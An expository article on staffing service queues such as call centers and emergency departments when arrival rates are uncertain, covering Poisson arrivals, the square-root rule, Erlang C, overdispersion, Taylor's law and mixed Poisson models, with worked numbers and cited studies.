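# Staffing when the rate of requests is uncertain and requests surge together

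## Staffing when arrivals are Poisson

Staffing a service means deciding how many people will be on duty before anyone knows how many requests will come. Call centers face this problem for every half-hour of the day. Emergency departments, help desks and the teams that answer AI systems' questions about decisions the systems cannot make alone face it too. Requests pile up if there are too few staff, and the employer pays for idle time if there are too many. *Telephone Call Centers*, a research review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reports that staff account for 60 to 70 percent of operating expenses in most call centers.

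Staffing calculations use queueing theory, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang began in the early twentieth century with his work on telephone traffic. His standard model treats requests as a Poisson process, the pattern that appears when many people each make requests rarely and independently. Under that assumption, a short formula gives the number of staff needed, and large teams need much less spare capacity relative to their workload than small ones.

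### Requests, staff and offered load

In a service queue, each arriving request occupies one member of staff for a period called the handling time. Work on a request starts at once if someone is free; otherwise the request waits. In the simplest case, staff take waiting requests in order of arrival. A pool is a group of staff who can all take requests from the same queue. The basic model leaves out some features of real call centers, including busy signals, callers who hang up and callers who try again later.

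The arrival rate is the expected number of requests per unit of time. The offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time, and it equals the average number of staff who would be busy if no request had to wait. If a service expects 1,200 requests an hour and each takes 5 minutes, it has 6,000 minutes of work an hour. One person supplies 60 minutes of work an hour, so the offered load is 100. A service with 100 requests an hour that take an hour each has the same load.

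The number of staff must exceed the load. With 100 people for a load of 100, the queue would grow without limit, because requests come unevenly and staff who are idle during a lull cannot use that time to serve later requests. The excess of staff over load is called safety staffing, and its size depends on how much the number of requests varies around its expected value.

### Why independent requests form a Poisson process

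Suppose the service has 1.2 million customers, and in any given hour each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a request. The expected number of requests is 1,200. Each customer makes either no request or one, so the variance per customer is 0.001 × 0.999. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the hourly total is 1,198.8, almost the same as the mean. The gap would shrink if there were more customers and each made requests more rarely, with the expected total still 1,200. In the limit, the count has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then the square root of 1,200, about 35, and roughly two-thirds of hours have between 1,165 and 1,235 requests.

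A Poisson process extends this from one hour to the whole timeline. The count in any period has a Poisson distribution, and counts in periods that do not overlap are independent, so a busy minute does not make the next one any more or less likely to be busy.

The result does not depend on how individual customers behave. *The law of thin processes* (2025) gives a compact version: if you combine n independent copies of any pattern of arrivals and keep each arrival with a chance of 1/n, the outcome approaches a Poisson process as n grows. This process keeps only the original pattern's average rate at each moment. Grigelionis proved the first theorem of this kind in 1963, for many independent sources that each produce few events.

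Chen and Xia (2011), in *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes*, derived limits on the error of the approximation for a finite number of customers. For the 1.2 million independent customers, the limit is 0.001, so any probability about the hourly count is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The limits also cover customers whose requests depend on one another, but each dependent pair adds a term. If all 1.2 million customers depend on each other, there are about 720 billion pairs, and the limit rises far above 1, where it no longer constrains the error in a probability.

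Everything in the Poisson model therefore depends on customers' requests being independent. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) lists independence among the assumptions of the model that call centers use most. The assumption is reasonable when customers have unrelated reasons to call, but it fails when one event gives many of them the same reason at the same moment. Even a correlation of less than one in a million between the requests of every pair of customers would double the variance in the example.

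Brown and colleagues also tested the Poisson assumption on a year of call-center records from an Israeli bank. They divided the day into six-minute blocks, short enough for the rate to stay nearly constant, and checked whether the arrival times within each block were consistent with a Poisson process. They found no sign of a departure from one in 420 calls that arrived between 11:12 and 11:18 on weekdays in November and December 1999. They did find a departure in the full set of roughly 48,000 ordinary calls from those two months, but it was so small that only a sample of that size could reveal it.

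This is good evidence, but only about how calls are spread within each block, because the test takes the number of calls in each block as given. It cannot detect a rate that is higher on some days than on others. In large services, the counts often vary by more than the Poisson model allows, as Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found for New York City's 311 line in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*.

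### The square-root rule

Imagining a service with unlimited staff, where every request starts as soon as it arrives, helps turn the variance into a number of staff. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (Heemskerk, Mandjes and Mathijsen, 2020) sets out the argument. With Poisson arrivals, the number of staff busy at a given moment also has a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the offered load R and a standard deviation of √R. With a load of 100, the number busy is usually between 90 and 110.

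Now return to a finite staff and ask how often that number would reach the staff on duty. For a large load the Poisson distribution is close to the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so the answer depends only on how many standard deviations the staff lies above the load. Writing β for that number gives the square-root rule:

staff = R + β√R

The manager chooses β from the chance of waiting that the service is willing to accept. In the normal approximation this chance is 1 − Φ(β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations above its mean. A 10 percent chance of waiting gives β = 1.28. For a load of 100, the rule then gives 100 + 1.28 × 10 = 112.8, or 113 staff after rounding up. For a load of 1,000, which is 12,000 requests an hour at 5 minutes each, it gives 1,000 + 1.28 × 31.6 = 1,040.4, or 1,041 staff. Reducing the chance of waiting to 1 percent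 requires β = 2.33, which raises the staff needed for a load of 100 from 113 to 124.

The 10 percent is somewhat optimistic. In the imagined service no queue ever forms, whereas in a real one the requests that found everybody busy are still there when the next ones arrive. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the correction that Halfin and Whitt published in 1981. As the load grows and β stays fixed, the chance of waiting approaches

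1 / (1 + β Φ(β) / φ(β))

where φ(β) is the height of the normal curve at β. For β = 1.28 this comes to about 13 percent. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, proved that the true chance always lies above this limit and falls towards it as the load increases, so a small service does slightly worse than a large one with the same β.

The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait, based on the offered load and the number of staff. The result is exact if arrivals are Poisson, handling times are exponentially distributed (many short, a few long) and nobody gives up waiting. The average wait and the share of requests answered within a set time follow directly from this probability.

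Erlang C gives a 14 percent chance of waiting with 113 staff and a load of 100, and a 13 percent chance with 1,041 staff and a load of 1,000. Holding the chance to 10 percent would take 115 and 1,046 staff, so the rule falls short by two people in the first case and five in the second. This supports the remark in *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) that the large-system approximations are already accurate for small systems. Unlike the exact formula, the rule also lets a manager see without a calculation that four times the load needs twice the margin.

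With a smaller β, agents are busier and service is still quick. Gans and colleagues describe a call center with 100 agents that receives 2,850 calls per half-hour of one minute each, which gives a load of 95 and a β of about 0.5. The agents are busy 95 percent of the time. About half the callers have to wait, and those who do are answered after 12 seconds on average. Gans and colleagues report that the best large call centers come close to this in practice.

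### Why a larger pool needs a smaller margin

In the running example, the margin above the load falls from 13 percent to 4 percent when the load grows from 100 to 1,000. This economy of scale arises because the standard deviation grows only about threefold (the square root of ten) when the load grows tenfold.

A firm needs fewer people if it merges teams. Ten separate teams, each with a load of 100, need 113 people each, or 1,130 in all. One pool with the combined load needs 1,041 for the same β, a saving of 89. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, when teams are separate, staff in one can sit idle while requests wait in another. This cannot happen in a single pool, and when one group of customers is busy, demand from the rest is usually ordinary or low.

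Requests that do wait also wait for less time in the large pool. Their average wait is the mean handling time divided by the number of staff above the load. This is 300 seconds divided by 13, or 23 seconds, for the small team and about 7 seconds for the large pool.

Two simpler rules show why the square root is the right scale. One keeps the margin at 13 people however large the service becomes, and the other keeps it at 13 percent. All three rules agree at a load of 100. The Erlang C formula gives these results at a load of 1,000:

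| Rule for the margin | Staff at a load of 1,000 | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Always 13 people | 1,013 | 58 percent |
| Square root, β = 1.28 | 1,041 | 13 percent |
| Always 13 percent | 1,130 | below 0.01 percent |

As the service grows, waiting becomes normal with the fixed margin. The proportional margin nearly eliminates waiting but requires 89 more people than the square-root rule. Halfin and Whitt proved that, as the load increases, only a margin proportional to the square root of the load keeps the chance of waiting from approaching 0 or 1.

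The saving from merging the ten teams also depends on their arrivals being independent, because merging saves little if their busy spells coincide. It depends on an accurate load estimate as well. Gans and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which planners forecast an arrival rate for each half-hour, feed it into Erlang C as if it were certain, and read off the number of staff needed. A center that never closes does this 1,440 times for a 30-day month. If the true rate is 5 percent higher than forecast, the team of 113 faces a load of 105 and still copes, with longer waits. But the pool of 1,041 faces a load of 1,050, and its queue grows for as long as the higher rate lasts.

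## How much more real arrivals vary than Poisson arrivals

Even a small error in the forecast rate can overwhelm a large pool, so planners need to know how much real arrivals vary around their expected number. The usual measure is the dispersion ratio, which is the variance of the number of arrivals in an interval divided by the mean. It equals 1 for Poisson arrivals. A variance above the mean is called overdispersion, and a ratio of 4 means that the standard deviation is twice that of Poisson arrivals with the same mean. Measured ratios range from little more than 1 for hourly arrivals at one emergency department to between 20 and 50 for a busy half-hour at one bank's call center.

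### Computing the ratio

Researchers count the arrivals in the same interval on many comparable days, such as 10:00 to 10:30 on Mondays, because they can't estimate a variance from a single count. They then divide the variance of the counts by their mean.

The interval can also be a whole day. In the longer 2002 version of their study of an Israeli bank, Brown and colleagues list daily counts of stock-trading calls for November and December 1999. The nine Mondays averaged 188.78 calls with a variance of 1,052.44, so the dispersion ratio is 5.6. For the other weekdays, the ratio ranges from 1.7 on Thursdays to 4.5 on Tuesdays.

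If the calls were Poisson with the same rate every week, a ratio computed from nine days would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Chance could therefore explain the Thursday figure, but not the Monday one. To test all five weekdays together, Brown and colleagues took the square root of each count. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about one quarter whatever its mean, which puts quiet and busy days on the same scale. The test statistic was 136, compared with an average of 39 for Poisson counts.

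### Why the same calls pass one Poisson test and fail another

These results don't necessarily contradict the same study's finding that calls within six-minute blocks are consistent with a Poisson process, because the two tests hold different things fixed.

Suppose 5 customers call between 11:12 and 11:18 one Monday, and 15 call in the same six-minute block a week later. If arrivals are Poisson at a steady rate within the block, each call is equally likely to come at any moment in it, independently of the others. Brown and colleagues tested only this spread of calls within blocks. Both Mondays pass the test if their calls are scattered at random over the six minutes, and the jump from 5 to 15 doesn't affect the result.

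The test of daily counts ignores when calls arrive within the day. It assumes that every Monday has the same expected number of calls, and this assumption fails. Brown and colleagues also tested ordinary service calls between 7 and 8 in the morning, in case early callers were more regular. The statistic was 143, and the expected value was again 39.

The calls can therefore be Poisson at every moment, with a rate that the weekday and the time of day do not fully determine. Whitt and Zhang (2016), in *A Data-Driven Model of an Emergency Department*, reached the same conclusion about patients at an Israeli hospital. Most of their within-day intervals passed the Poisson tests, but the daily totals varied more than the Poisson model allows. Kim and Whitt (2014), in *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?*, applied similar tests to call centers and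 hospitals. Later authors often cite these papers only for the Poisson result. *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?*, for example, correctly describes real arrivals as consistent with a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. But if a manager takes the rate from last month's average, the counts will still vary more than a Poisson model with that rate predicts.

Day-to-day differences explain only part of the excess variance at the bank. In the 2005 version of their paper, Brown and colleagues gave each of 101 weekdays its own level and multiplied it by a fixed profile of quarter-hours. On the square-root scale, the remaining variance was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for Poisson counts. After adjustment for how busy the day was, quarter-hour counts still varied by about 43 percent more than the Poisson model allows, so the rate must also have drifted within days. *Modeling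 Daily Arrivals to a Telephone Call Center* (Avramidis, Deslauriers and L'Ecuyer, 2004) notes that earlier studies of call center data had found a variance above the mean in any interval and correlation between different periods of the same day.

### Removing the variation that a planner can predict

Planners know some of the variation in advance, and leaving it in the data inflates the ratio of variance to mean. Time of day can have a very large effect. Suppose a service expects 20 calls in each night interval and 100 in each day interval, and both are exactly Poisson. Pooling equal numbers of night and day intervals gives a mean of 60 and a variance of 1,660. The ratio is then about 28, even though the service has no overdispersion. Day of the week and holidays inflate the ratio in the same way.

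Whitt and Zhang counted 23,409 patients over 175 days at the internal medicine unit of the emergency department of Rambam Hospital in Haifa, an average of 133.8 a day. Sundays, the start of the Israeli working week, averaged 162 patients, and Saturdays 105. The dispersion ratio for all 175 daily totals is about 4.2. It falls to 1.51 when each day is compared with the average for its weekday, and to 1.21 when the model also allows for each week's own level. Poisson arrivals would produce a ratio of at least 1.21 by chance about one time in twenty.

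The relevant ratio depends on what the planner knows when setting the staff. Whitt and Zhang prefer 1.51 for applications, because planners always know the weekday but usually don't know the level of the coming week. With a good forecast of the week, the relevant ratio would be closer to 1.21. One week in February 2005 had only 760 patients, against a weekly average of 936, and Whitt and Zhang could not explain the drop. They kept that week in the data because such unanticipated events do occur.

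### Taylor's law

A single ratio of variance to mean may not be enough for a service with busy and quiet periods, because the ratio can rise with the number of arrivals. Hong and colleagues examined this for New York's 311 line, which takes calls about city services. They divided the day into 144 ten-minute intervals and computed the mean and variance of the number of calls in each interval over 96 weekdays from July to November 2017. The counts varied more than Poisson counts would, especially during the peak hours of 9:00 to 16:00.

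They then plotted the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the mean and fitted a straight line. A straight line on these scales corresponds to a power law:

variance = c × mean^b

Here c is a constant and b is the slope of the line, which was 1.21. The line accounted for 97.74 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the variance (the R²). The relation is called Taylor's law, after the ecologist who described it in 1961 for counts of a species at different places or times.

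With an exponent of 1, the variance is proportional to the mean, so the dispersion ratio is the same in quiet and busy intervals. Poisson arrivals have an exponent of 1 and a ratio of 1, but a service with a ratio of 3 at every hour also has an exponent of 1. The exponent therefore measures how overdispersion grows with the mean, not how large it is. With an exponent of 2, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. This happens when one random factor scales the rate for the whole day, so that a day with 10 percent more calls than usual at noon also has 10 percent more at midnight.

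If the mean grows tenfold, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 3.2 when the exponent is 1, as it is for Poisson arrivals, and by a factor of 10 when the exponent is 2. With New York's exponent of 1.21, it grows by a factor of 4.0, fairly close to the Poisson case.

Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2014), in *Scaling and Modeling of Call Center Arrivals*, applied the same method to 21 weekdays of July 2001 at a large US bank's call center and found a higher exponent of 1.63, with an R² of 0.99. Other months of 2001 and 2002 gave similar results.

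Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2010), in *Queueing Models with Uncertain Arrival Rate*, studied calls to the retail queue of an Israeli bank on 263 regular weekdays between April 2007 and April 2008. They needed two fitted lines, one for midnight to 10:30 and one for the rest of the day, because intervals with the same mean had different variances in the two periods. Their earlier presentation, *Uncertainty in the Demand for Service* (2009), covers 194 weeks at an Israeli emergency department. They fitted the standard deviation, so the table shows their slopes doubled for comparison with the others.

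| Service | Length of interval | Exponent of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| New York 311 line | 10 minutes | 1.21 |
| US bank | 10 minutes | 1.63 |
| Israeli bank, Tuesdays and Wednesdays | 5 minutes | 1.45 and 1.59 |
| Israeli bank, Tuesdays and Wednesdays | 30 minutes | 1.61 and 1.75 |
| Israeli emergency department | 1 hour | 0.99 |
| Israeli emergency department | 3 hours | 1.05 |

Hong and colleagues take exponents between 1 and 2 as a sign that neither the Poisson model nor a single random factor for the day is adequate. The regressions support this less strongly than their high R² suggests, because a single daily factor can also produce an intermediate exponent in a service whose counts range from small to large. Suppose a random factor with a standard deviation of 10 percent scales the whole day. The count then has its ordinary Poisson variance plus a part that grows with the square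 of the mean, so the dispersion ratio is 1.1 at a mean of 10, 2 at 100 and 11 at 1,000. A straight line fitted to the variance against the mean at these three points, on logarithmic scales, has a slope of 1.5 and an R² of 0.99.

Maman and colleagues ran into this difficulty with emergency department data. When they accounted for the Poisson part of the variation separately, the exponent for three-hour intervals rose from 1.05 to 1.19, but the two fitted curves were almost identical.

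The regressions also compare different times of day within one service, not small services with large ones or one service as it grows. A manager who expects twice as many customers next year can use the exponent to predict the new variance only by assuming that growth affects variance in the same way as the change from a quiet hour to a busy one. That assumption could fail if, for example, the new customers call for different reasons.

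Some predictable variation also remains in these estimates. The 311 figures pool all weekdays over five months, so regular differences between Mondays and Fridays count as variance. The Israeli bank's figures cover a full year, so they include any seasonal change. A planner with a good forecast would face less variation than these estimates indicate.

### Why longer intervals have higher ratios

The exponent for the Israeli bank is higher for half-hours than for five-minute intervals, and the dispersion ratio differs much more. At a time of day with 1,000 expected calls per half-hour, or 167 per five minutes, Maman and colleagues' fitted lines give a ratio between 6 and 10 for five minutes and between 32 and 51 for the half-hour. For Mondays from 14:30 to 15:00, when the bank received 908 calls on average, their fitted distribution has a ratio of 20.

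The ratio rises with the length of the interval because the effects of an unusual rate accumulate. If the rate is 20 percent above normal all morning, every five-minute interval adds extra calls to the half-hour total, whereas whether a particular customer calls at 10:02 or 10:04 has little effect on it. If the rate's deviation from normal lasts for the whole half-hour, the part of the ratio above 1 should be six times as large for the half-hour as for five minutes. From the five-minute figures, this predicts ratios between 33 and 53, very close to those from the half-hour lines, so an unusual rate at this bank typically lasted at least half an hour.

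Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for a rate that drifts at random and keeps returning to its long-run average. For an interval of length t,

dispersion ratio = 1 + C × [1 − (1 − e^(−κt)) / (κt)]

where κ is the speed at which the rate returns to its average, and C is the excess above 1 that the ratio approaches in very long intervals. C is larger for services with more arrivals if their exponent is above 1. If κ is 1 per hour, a deviation shrinks by nearly two-thirds in an hour. A six-minute interval then has only 5 percent of the eventual excess, a one-hour interval 37 percent and a ten-hour interval 90 percent. Arrivals can thus look almost Poisson over a few minutes and be strongly overdispersed over a working day.

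The emergency department shows the same pattern with lower ratios. Maman and colleagues' lines imply a ratio of about 1.2 for an hour with 10 expected patients and about 1.4 for three hours with 30. In Whitt and Zhang's data from the internal medicine unit, the ratio is 1.5 for days, after the weekday adjustment, and 3.3 for weeks. The weekly ratio falls to 1.9 without the unexplained low week in February.

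A dispersion ratio or an exponent therefore means little unless the interval length is reported with it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their regression is heuristic and that its result depends on the interval chosen. Maman and colleagues list this dependence as an open problem in both of their presentations.

### Which services the evidence covers

The measurements come from bank call centers in Israel and the United States, one city's information line and one hospital's emergency department. In all of them, people decide for themselves when to call or come. Appointments, by contrast, spread arrivals out. Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) report a ratio close to 0.5 for an outpatient clinic in South Korea, which means that its arrivals vary less than Poisson arrivals. However, Kim, Whitt and Cha note in *A Data-Driven Model of an Appointment-Generated Arrival Process at an Outpatient Clinic*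 that missed appointments, unscheduled visits and patients who come early or late can still cause considerable variation.

The data also contain little information about surges, because researchers usually removed exceptional days before measuring. Brown and colleagues left out holidays and days with obvious outliers when they fitted their model of daily levels. Zhang and colleagues dropped weekends and public holidays, and Maman and colleagues excluded five weeks of war from the hospital records. These exclusions are reasonable for planning ordinary days, so a ratio of 1.5 or even 50 describes normal operation. The variance could be far higher on a day when one event prompts thousands of people to call.

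None of these data sets consists of requests generated by software. The closest comparison in this literature is Internet traffic. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have found that extreme values in this traffic are far more common than under a normal distribution, and that dependence lasts over long periods.

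## The arrival rate as a random quantity

Poisson arrivals at a fixed rate have a dispersion ratio of 1. Researchers who need a higher ratio usually keep the Poisson model for arrivals within an interval and treat the rate as random. Each day has its own random rate, and that day's requests arrive as a Poisson process at that rate. This is the mixed Poisson model, and mathematicians call the arrivals a Cox process or a doubly stochastic Poisson process. The model is consistent with the Israeli bank's records, in which calls were Poisson within six-minute blocks but daily totals varied more than a fixed rate would produce.

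### The variance formula

Write N for the number of requests in an interval and Λ for the number expected at that day's rate. On days with a given Λ, N is Poisson, so its mean and its variance both equal Λ. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so on those days the mean of N² is Λ + Λ². Averaging over all days gives

E(N²) = E(Λ) + E(Λ²)

The mean of N over all days is E(Λ). Subtracting the square of this mean leaves

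Var(N) = E(Λ) + E(Λ²) − [E(Λ)]² = E(Λ) + Var(Λ)

The Poisson variance, E(Λ), is the variance the count would have if the rate never changed, and the rate variance, Var(Λ), is the variance of the rate itself. If each day's rate lasts much longer than a call, the same formula, with the offered load in place of the expected count, gives the variance of the number of staff who would be busy if nobody had to wait.

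Suppose the load is 90 on half of all days and 110 on the other half. It averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the Poisson variance and the rate variance are both 100, and the total variance is 200. For a service ten times as large, with a load of 900 or 1,100, the Poisson variance is 1,000 and the rate variance is 10,000.

| Average load | Poisson variance | Rate variance | Total variance | Standard deviation as a share of the load |
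|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 14.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 10.0 percent |

With a constant rate, the last column would fall from 10 percent to 3.2 percent and then to 1 percent, so large pools would need only small margins. If the rate has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its mean, the relative variation never falls below 10 percent, however large the service becomes.

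The two variances are equal when the load is 1 divided by the square of the rate's relative standard deviation. That load is 100 for a relative standard deviation of 10 percent and 400 for one of 5 percent. In *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) derive a boundary of the same form. They show that uncertainty about the rate dominates when its relative standard deviation is above a threshold proportional to 1/√(average load), and that Poisson variation dominates below it.

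The example assumes that the relative standard deviation stays at 10 percent as the service grows. It would fall if the new customers' busy and quiet days were unrelated to those of existing customers. The measured exponents of Taylor's law, mostly between 1 and 2, suggest that it falls with volume in many services, though more slowly than the relative Poisson variation.

A random rate can also describe customers whose requests depend on one another, because every customer's chance of making a request rises and falls with the same Λ.

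### How long an unusual rate lasts

The formula uses one value of Λ for the whole interval. Heemskerk, Kuhn and Mandjes (2017), in *Rare-event analysis of mixed Poisson random variables, and applications in staffing*, study a rate that changes to a new, independent value at regular times. If the rate takes ten values within the interval, high and low values partly cancel, and the variance due to the rate is a tenth as large. In the example with an average of 1,000, the total variance is then 2,000 instead of 11,000.

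Their numerical experiments also showed that a service can need fewer staff when handling times are more variable, a result they call astounding. The variance formula helps explain this. When the rate changes quickly, the rate variance of the number of busy staff is proportional to the average of the shorter of two randomly chosen handling times. This average is five minutes if every call takes five minutes, but two and a half minutes if handling times are exponential with the same mean, so the rate variance is half as large in the exponential case.

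### What the measured ratios imply about the rate

Dividing the variance formula by the mean and rearranging it gives the relative standard deviation of the rate from two numbers that a planner can measure:

relative standard deviation of the rate = √[(dispersion ratio − 1) / mean count]

The table applies this to three of the services from the previous section and to a European retail bank whose call data Bassamboo and colleagues present.

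| Service and interval | Mean count | Dispersion ratio | Relative standard deviation of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli emergency department, one day, adjusted for weekday | 134 | 1.5 | 6 percent |
| Israeli bank, stock-trading calls, Mondays | 189 | 5.6 | 16 percent |
| Israeli bank, retail calls, Mondays 14:30 to 15:00 | 908 | 20 | 14 percent |
| European bank, Mondays 8:00 to 10:00 | 943 | 66 | 26 percent |

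The arrival rates of the two Israeli call queues vary by about the same proportion of their means, but the retail queue has a dispersion ratio almost four times as high because it receives more calls in the interval. The relative standard deviation is therefore better for comparing services of different sizes, although it still depends on the length of the interval.

Bassamboo and colleagues used 52 weeks of data from 2004 for the European bank. On weekdays, the standard deviation of the call count was 22 to 34 percent of the mean, whereas Poisson arrivals would give 3.3 to 3.6 percent. On Sundays, which averaged only 139 calls, it was 148 percent. A standard deviation that large suggests that a few very unusual Sundays account for most of the variation. These figures include variation from seasons, trends and holidays, so the 26 percent for Mondays, for example, describes the uncertainty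 of a planner who knows only the day of the week.

### Estimating the distribution of the rate

Estimating how often the rate will be 20 percent above average requires the whole distribution of Λ, not just its variance. Nobody observes Λ directly, only the counts that result from it. Jongbloed and Koole (2001), in *Managing uncertainty in call centres using Poisson mixtures*, estimate the distribution from past counts and use it to work out how many staff the service may need. They compare the result with the usual point forecast, a single number for the rate.

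One way to estimate the distribution is to assume that the rate follows a gamma distribution, which takes only positive values and has two adjustable parameters, enough to match any mean and variance. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution. For a mean m and a shape parameter k,

Var(Λ) = m²/k and Var(N) = m + m²/k

The relative standard deviation of the rate is 1/√k, so a large k means a nearly constant rate. For the stock-trading calls on Mondays, k is about 41, although nine Mondays are too few to estimate it with any precision.

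The gamma distribution is still a common choice. *Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* (2015) uses it because the resulting negative binomial distribution makes the model easy to fit to data. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) fits a negative binomial model in which the expected number of calls depends on the weekday and the previous count, so the remaining overdispersion measures only what those predictors leave unexplained.

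Jongbloed and Koole also estimate the distribution without assuming a particular shape. The standard method finds the rates, and the probability of each, that make the observed counts most likely. This gives a short list of rates. The list can represent a service with two distinct kinds of day, such as days when customers have just received their bills and days when they have not, whereas a gamma distribution has only one peak. With few days of data, however, the list reflects chance variation in the sample. It also rarely includes rates far above any in the records.

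Once the planner has a distribution, they calculate a prediction interval for the rate, a range that should contain the rate on, say, 90 percent of days. Suppose the load has a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The 90 percent interval runs from 84 to 117. The planner puts each end into the Erlang C formula and finds the number of staff needed to keep the chance of waiting at or below 10 percent.

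| Load | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 84 (low end) | 98 |
| 100 (point forecast) | 115 |
| 117 (high end) | 133 |

A calculation from the point forecast alone gives 115 staff and doesn't show that the right number could be 98 or 133. At the low end of the interval, members of a team of 115 are busy 73 percent of the time. At the high end, the load exceeds the number of staff and the queue keeps growing. Which number to schedule depends on the cost of waiting compared with the cost of idle staff.

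The interval has to be for the arrival rate, not the number of arrivals. Erlang C already accounts for Poisson variation around a given rate, so using the wider interval for the number of arrivals would count that variation twice.

### Why a point forecast is too optimistic

In a well-staffed service, forecast errors do not cancel out, and short waits on quiet days do not make up for long ones on busy days. Few requests wait even at the expected load, so a busy day can add many more waits than a quiet day can remove.

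The next table shows this for the team of 113 that the square-root rule gives for a load of 100. The middle column uses the normal approximation behind that rule, and the last column gives the exact Erlang C results.

| Load | Chance of waiting, normal approximation | Chance of waiting, Erlang C |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 14 percent |
| 110 | 39 percent | 69 percent |
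| 90 or 110 with equal odds | 20 percent | 35 percent |

The average load matches the forecast, but the chance of waiting is twice what the planner expected, or more than twice with Erlang C. The Erlang C figure for a load of 110 applies only if that load lasts long enough for the queue to settle at its long-run level. With five-minute calls, that takes several hours. Over a single half-hour that starts with a short queue, the chance of waiting would be lower.

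Even the 20 percent is slightly too low as a description of what customers experience. It gives both kinds of day equal weight, although more requests arrive on the busy days. Steckley, Henderson and Mehrotra (2005), in *Performance Measures for Service Systems with a Random Arrival Rate*, give the correct average. If f(Λ) is the share of requests that receive prompt service at rate Λ, then over many days the share is approximately

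E[Λ f(Λ)] / E(Λ)

In the example, this weighting raises the share of requests that wait from 20 to 22 percent under the normal approximation. Steckley and colleagues point out that Chen and Henderson (2001) left out the weighting, so their results do not apply directly to a service whose arrival rate varies.

They also proved that a forecast based on the average rate overstates performance whenever f is decreasing and concave, meaning that each further increase in the rate lowers performance more than the one before. Concavity is a reasonable assumption for a service with enough staff, but not for one that is badly understaffed. With 90 staff for a load of 100, the normal approximation gives an 84 percent chance of waiting. If the load is instead 90 or 110 with equal odds, the share of requests that wait falls to 76 percent, because a service this short of staff gains more on quiet days than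 it loses on busy ones.

### Simulations of a call center with a random rate

Steckley and colleagues simulated call centers to measure how far performance falls short of the forecast. They set the number of staff so that at least 90 percent of calls would be answered immediately if the rate were constant. They then let the rate vary from hour to hour around the same average, with all values in a fixed range equally likely. Their variance factor is the dispersion ratio of the hourly count, and they chose values of 1, 3 and 6 based on historical data from four call centers. The variance of the rate accounts for two-thirds of the total variance at a factor of 3 and five-sixths at a factor of 6.

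The table gives the percentage of calls answered immediately. In the first four rows, callers wait as long as necessary. In the last two, they hang up if the wait exceeds their patience, and the simulation counts those calls as not answered immediately.

| Calls per hour | Mean handling time | Mean patience | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 minutes | unlimited | 91 | 87 | 82 |
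| 1,000 | 5 minutes | unlimited | 90 | 87 | 82 |
| 4,000 | 5 minutes | unlimited | 91 | 88 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | unlimited | 91 | 85 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 90 | 88 | 86 |

In the worst of these cases, a planner expects 9 percent of calls to wait, but 24 percent do. Callers who hang up make the problem less severe because they no longer delay the people behind them, but this doesn't happen when requests are never withdrawn.

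Handling time matters because the number of staff has to match the number of calls in progress, not the number that arrive in an hour. At a factor of 6 and 1,000 calls an hour, the standard deviation of the rate is 7 percent of its mean. With five-minute calls, the load is 83, and the uncertain rate adds variance to the number of busy staff equal to 42 percent of the Poisson variance. With ten-minute calls, the load is 167, and that percentage doubles to 83.

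The first three rows show similar results for centers of different sizes only because the experiment gives larger centers more predictable rates. It holds the variance factor constant as the number of calls grows, so the rate's relative standard deviation falls. At a factor of 6, it is 14 percent for 250 calls an hour but only 3.5 percent for 4,000. If a center with 4,000 calls an hour had the same relative standard deviation as the medium-sized center, 7 percent, its variance factor would be 21. It would have about 360 staff for an average load of 333, and the load would exceed the number of staff in about one hour in six.

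Bassamboo and colleagues cite a later, 2009 paper by Steckley, Henderson and Mehrotra for evidence from real services that forecast errors can outweigh Poisson variation. The 2005 simulations assume that the queue has settled at its long-run level for each hour's rate, so they leave out the effects of a recent change in the rate.

### Performance in a single period

When the arrival rate is random, a service that answers 87 percent of calls promptly over the long run tends to have many excellent hours and a few terrible ones, rather than answering 87 percent promptly in every hour. Steckley and colleagues examined individual hours in the case with 1,000 five-minute calls an hour, 97 staff and a variance factor of 3. In many hours, well over 90 percent of calls were answered at once, but in some hours only about half were.

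They separate the variance of the hourly result into two parts:

variance of the share served at once = Var[f(Λ)] + E[σ²(Λ) / (Λt)]

Here t is the length of the period, and σ²(Λ) measures how much the results of individual calls vary at a given rate. The term with t in the denominator shrinks over a longer period with the same rate, because ordinary good and bad luck averages out. Var[f(Λ)] does not shrink, because every call in the period shares the same rate.

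At a factor of 6, the bad hours become worse and more frequent. At a factor of about 50, the results split into two groups, one near 100 percent and the other near zero, because the rate is almost always either well below or well above what the staff can handle. A center that receives 4,900 calls an hour reaches a factor of 50 if its rate has a standard deviation of just 10 percent.

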